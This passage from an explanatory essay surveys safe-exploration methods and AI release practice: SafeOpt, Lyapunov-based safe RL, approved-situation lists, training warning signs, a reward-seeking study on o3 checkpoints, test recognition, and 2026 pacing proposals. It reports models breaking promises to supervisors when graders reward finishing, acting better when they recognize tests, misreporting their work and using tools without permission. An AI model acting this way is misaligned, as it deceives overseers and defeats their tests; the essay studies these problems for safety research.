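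Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause published an algorithm of this type, SafeOpt, in 2015. It looks for the best setting of a system, such as the speed of the robot waiter in the earlier example, without trying an unsafe one. Suppose the tray must not tilt past its tipping point, and the developer knows that the margin before that point shrinks by at most 20 degrees for each extra meter per second. Tests at 1.0 m/s show a margin of at least 6 degrees, so every speed up to 1.3 m/s must be safe. Tests at 1.3 m/s show a margin of at least 3 degrees, which extends the safe range to 1.45 m/s. If tests there show at least 2 degrees, the limit rises to 1.55 m/s.

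SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every setting. It chooses between settings that might be best and settings whose results could enlarge the safe region. With high probability, it never tries an unsafe setting, and it eventually comes close to the best setting it can reach from the starting region.

The guarantee depends on the margin changing smoothly with speed. If the margin actually shrinks by 40 degrees per meter per second above 1.3 m/s, the margin at 1.45 m/s is −3 degrees and the robot drops the tray during a test that the algorithm classified as safe. A sudden change in the margin, such as when a loose floor tile trips the robot above a certain speed, breaks the assumption completely. SafeOpt also can't get past a range of unsafe speeds, so if speeds between 1.6 and 1.8 m/s shake the tray but 2.0 m/s is safe, it will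 never test 2.0 m/s.

Berkenkamp, Turchetta, Schoellig and Krause applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning in 2017. Their method learns a model of how a physical system moves and estimates the model's uncertainty. It also uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure. If this measure falls at every step, the system returns to rest. The method allows only states from which the measure falls even in the worst case within the model's uncertainty. For example, suppose the model predicts a fall of 0.10 from some state, give or take 0.15. The measure might rise, so the state is excluded. If more data from nearby safe states reduce the uncertainty to 0.06, the fall is at least 0.04 and the safe region can grow to include that state. In a simulation, the method improved a controller for an upside-down pendulum without letting it fall.

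This again requires smooth motion and a model whose uncertainty range contains the true dynamics. Both are plausible for a pendulum as long as it doesn't hit anything. They are much less plausible for language models, because changing one word in a request can change the response entirely. Nobody has a measure of distance between requests under which similar requests reliably lead to similarly safe behavior.

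### A growing list of approved situations

In the comments on Demski's post, Rohin Shah suggested using a trusted baseline policy outside a growing list of approved situations. This avoids the need for a distance. A coding agent might start with permission to write tests and documentation. If it needs to change a database, the baseline takes over, perhaps by asking an engineer. After enough successful trials on copies of databases, people could add that situation to the list. The suggestion is similar to the rule in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, where the baseline decides whenever the learned policy abstains.

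Something, such as a classifier, has to determine whether the current situation is on the list. Suppose 2% of tasks involve unapproved situations, the classifier mistakes 1% of those for approved ones, and the new policy causes harm in 5% of the misclassified cases. The rate of harm is then 0.02 · 0.01 · 0.05, or 1 in 100,000 tasks, which would use up the whole allowance for one of the ten steps. If users start giving the system stranger work, so that unapproved situations rise to 20% of tasks, the rate becomes 1 in 10,000 even though the policy hasn't changed.

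An entry can also be too broad. Some configuration files control who can access a company's systems, so "editing a configuration file" can be less harmless than it looks. A policy that can affect which situations come up might also bring about approved situations to avoid the baseline.

### Warning signs during training

Developers can look for problems before the final test by monitoring the policy's KL divergence from the anchor. A sudden rise shows that the policy has started to do something the anchor rarely did, unless a noisy estimator caused the spike, as may have happened in *Scaling Up RL*. The new behavior may be a useful skill or an exploit, so developers should check the estimator and read the responses whose probabilities rose most.

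Falling diversity is another sign. The developer can sample, say, 16 responses to each of a fixed set of prompts and count how many are meaningfully different. A sharp fall often means the policy has converged on one high-scoring pattern. But diversity can rise while the policy gets worse. In the example of responses A, B and C, reducing β from 1 to 0.5 makes the three responses more equally likely, but the true reward falls from 0.14 to 0.06.

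The most direct sign that the reward model has lost accuracy is a widening gap between its predictions and fresh human judgments. Suppose it predicts that people will prefer the new policy's responses to the anchor's 70% of the time, but in a new sample of 200 comparisons, they do so only 55% of the time. The standard error is 3.5 points, so a gap of 15 points is very unlikely to be chance. The developer should retrain the reward model before continuing. The comparisons must be new because the reward model may still fit its training data well long after it has stopped being accurate on the policy's current output.

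Fresh judgments still can't reveal harms that people don't notice. All of these signs also depend on averages, so none of them would show a change that affects one response in 100,000.

### Drift across one training run

A policy might also learn to do whatever its grader, the process that scores its responses, seems to reward. Such a policy behaves just like one that tries to follow the developers' wishes, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart and applies it to four checkpoints from a single training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training.

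They fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, stating that the grader prefers one thing and the developers prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the two copies then behave differently, and the difference matches the grader's stated preferences, the grader has more influence than the developers. The documents have to describe two parties with opposite preferences because, in early trials with documents about only one party, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing.

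Most of the preferences concerned harmless habits, such as whether to build a list in Python with a loop. On average across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence relative to users or developers rose during training. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests, and results were mixed in the other two.

The researchers then tested honesty with a programming task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor not to use a particular tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

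| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, developers want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, developers want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint kept its promise most reliably when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, so a test that seemed to reward honesty would have made it look better than the early checkpoint. A test about falsifying reports to regulators produced a similar pattern.

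This is strong evidence about one run. Højmark and colleagues caution that other runs might differ, and most of their tasks were short programming problems. They also had to adjust the documents extensively before the method worked, so finding no effect in a new model would be hard to interpret. Support comes from models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on programming tests. In one of these, a 120-billion-parameter model, the shift toward the grader's preference on short Python tasks averaged 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model.

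The o3 checkpoints didn't come from a series of accepted anchors, but the result is another reason to compare each new policy with both the first anchor and the previous one. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the grader's influence could be a warning sign that training is rewarding unintended behavior, though nobody has yet validated the method for this.

### When a policy recognizes a test

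Estimating a policy's rate of harm from clean trials assumes that the policy behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. If it recognizes a test and behaves better because of it, that trial provides no evidence about what it does elsewhere. Suppose it recognizes 90% of the tests and never causes harm in them. Only one trial in ten is informative, so 530,000 clean trials provide only as much evidence as 53,000 would if it recognized none. If it recognizes every test, even a billion clean trials wouldn't put an upper bound on the rate of harm in real use. The developer usually doesn't know what share of the tests the policy recognizes.

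Training can make this worse. If developers reject or retrain every policy that misbehaves in a test, the remaining policies may behave well generally, or only in situations that look like tests. Højmark and colleagues found it hard to separate the motive to follow users' preferences from the motive to earn reward, even in tests of reward-seeking. In some transcripts, a model followed the users' preference because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice.

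More realistic tests reduce the problem. Teaching the model a belief through fine-tuning also helps, because a model can easily suspect a trick when the belief is only stated in the prompt. But Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether their fine-tuning method will keep working on more capable models, which might recognize that someone has altered their beliefs. Monitoring real use provides evidence without having to simulate that use, although a policy that seeks approval may treat the monitor as another grader. The developer can limit the harm from a mistake by giving a new anchor low-stakes work first.

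### Release decisions in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) describes the model in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* as better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

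The decision resembles a rule that requires improvement on several measures at once. A combined score might have let the gain in ability outweigh the loss of honesty. Comparing the model with its predecessor also revealed the decline, which a fixed passing mark might have hidden.

A developer can use a model it hasn't released to the public to generate training data, judge responses or write code for the next model. For iterated training, a test before internal use therefore matters more than one before public release. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models. It had also paused some frontier training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI, it held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, and restarted one on August 28 under new safety and security requirements.

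### A waiting period between models

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a related rule for the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls for laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. He also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models.

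Testing before moving the anchor can apply to everything a model contributes to its successor, including research and code. As a first experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

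In fourteen days, about 1,600 copies of a model working in parallel could complete 530,000 hour-long trials. But one person spending five minutes on each result would need about 44,000 hours to check them all, or 22 years of full-time work. The developer would therefore have to use automatic graders for most of the checking, and these might miss the same harms as the graders used in training.

Some critics consider the proposal far too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. For Anthropic's 14-day wait, the estimated delays are about two weeks and four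 weeks, respectively. Lifland still calls waiting periods promising, but wants a longer one, limits on the computing power companies devote to AI research, and a pause while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where the only safe choice is to stop the car. Häggström considers it optimistic to expect six more generations of models once AI begins to improve itself rapidly, and even with six, waiting 14 days after each would add only 84 days. Amodei argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because the technology can bring great benefits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most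 problems with current systems but doubts that careful work and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

Others object to the kind of control Amodei wants. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already argued in September for relying on product liability instead of government approval. Developers would decide when a model is safe enough and pay for the damage if they were wrong. Officials wouldn't have to make a judgment they may be poorly equipped to make, but paying afterward can't undo a catastrophe. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

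Another question is who should judge the tests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race. A company in that position has reasons to accept a doubtful candidate policy. Lifland expects disputes over which models to block no matter who decides, because the science of risk assessment is immature. Even so, Lifland would rather give governments that power than trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.
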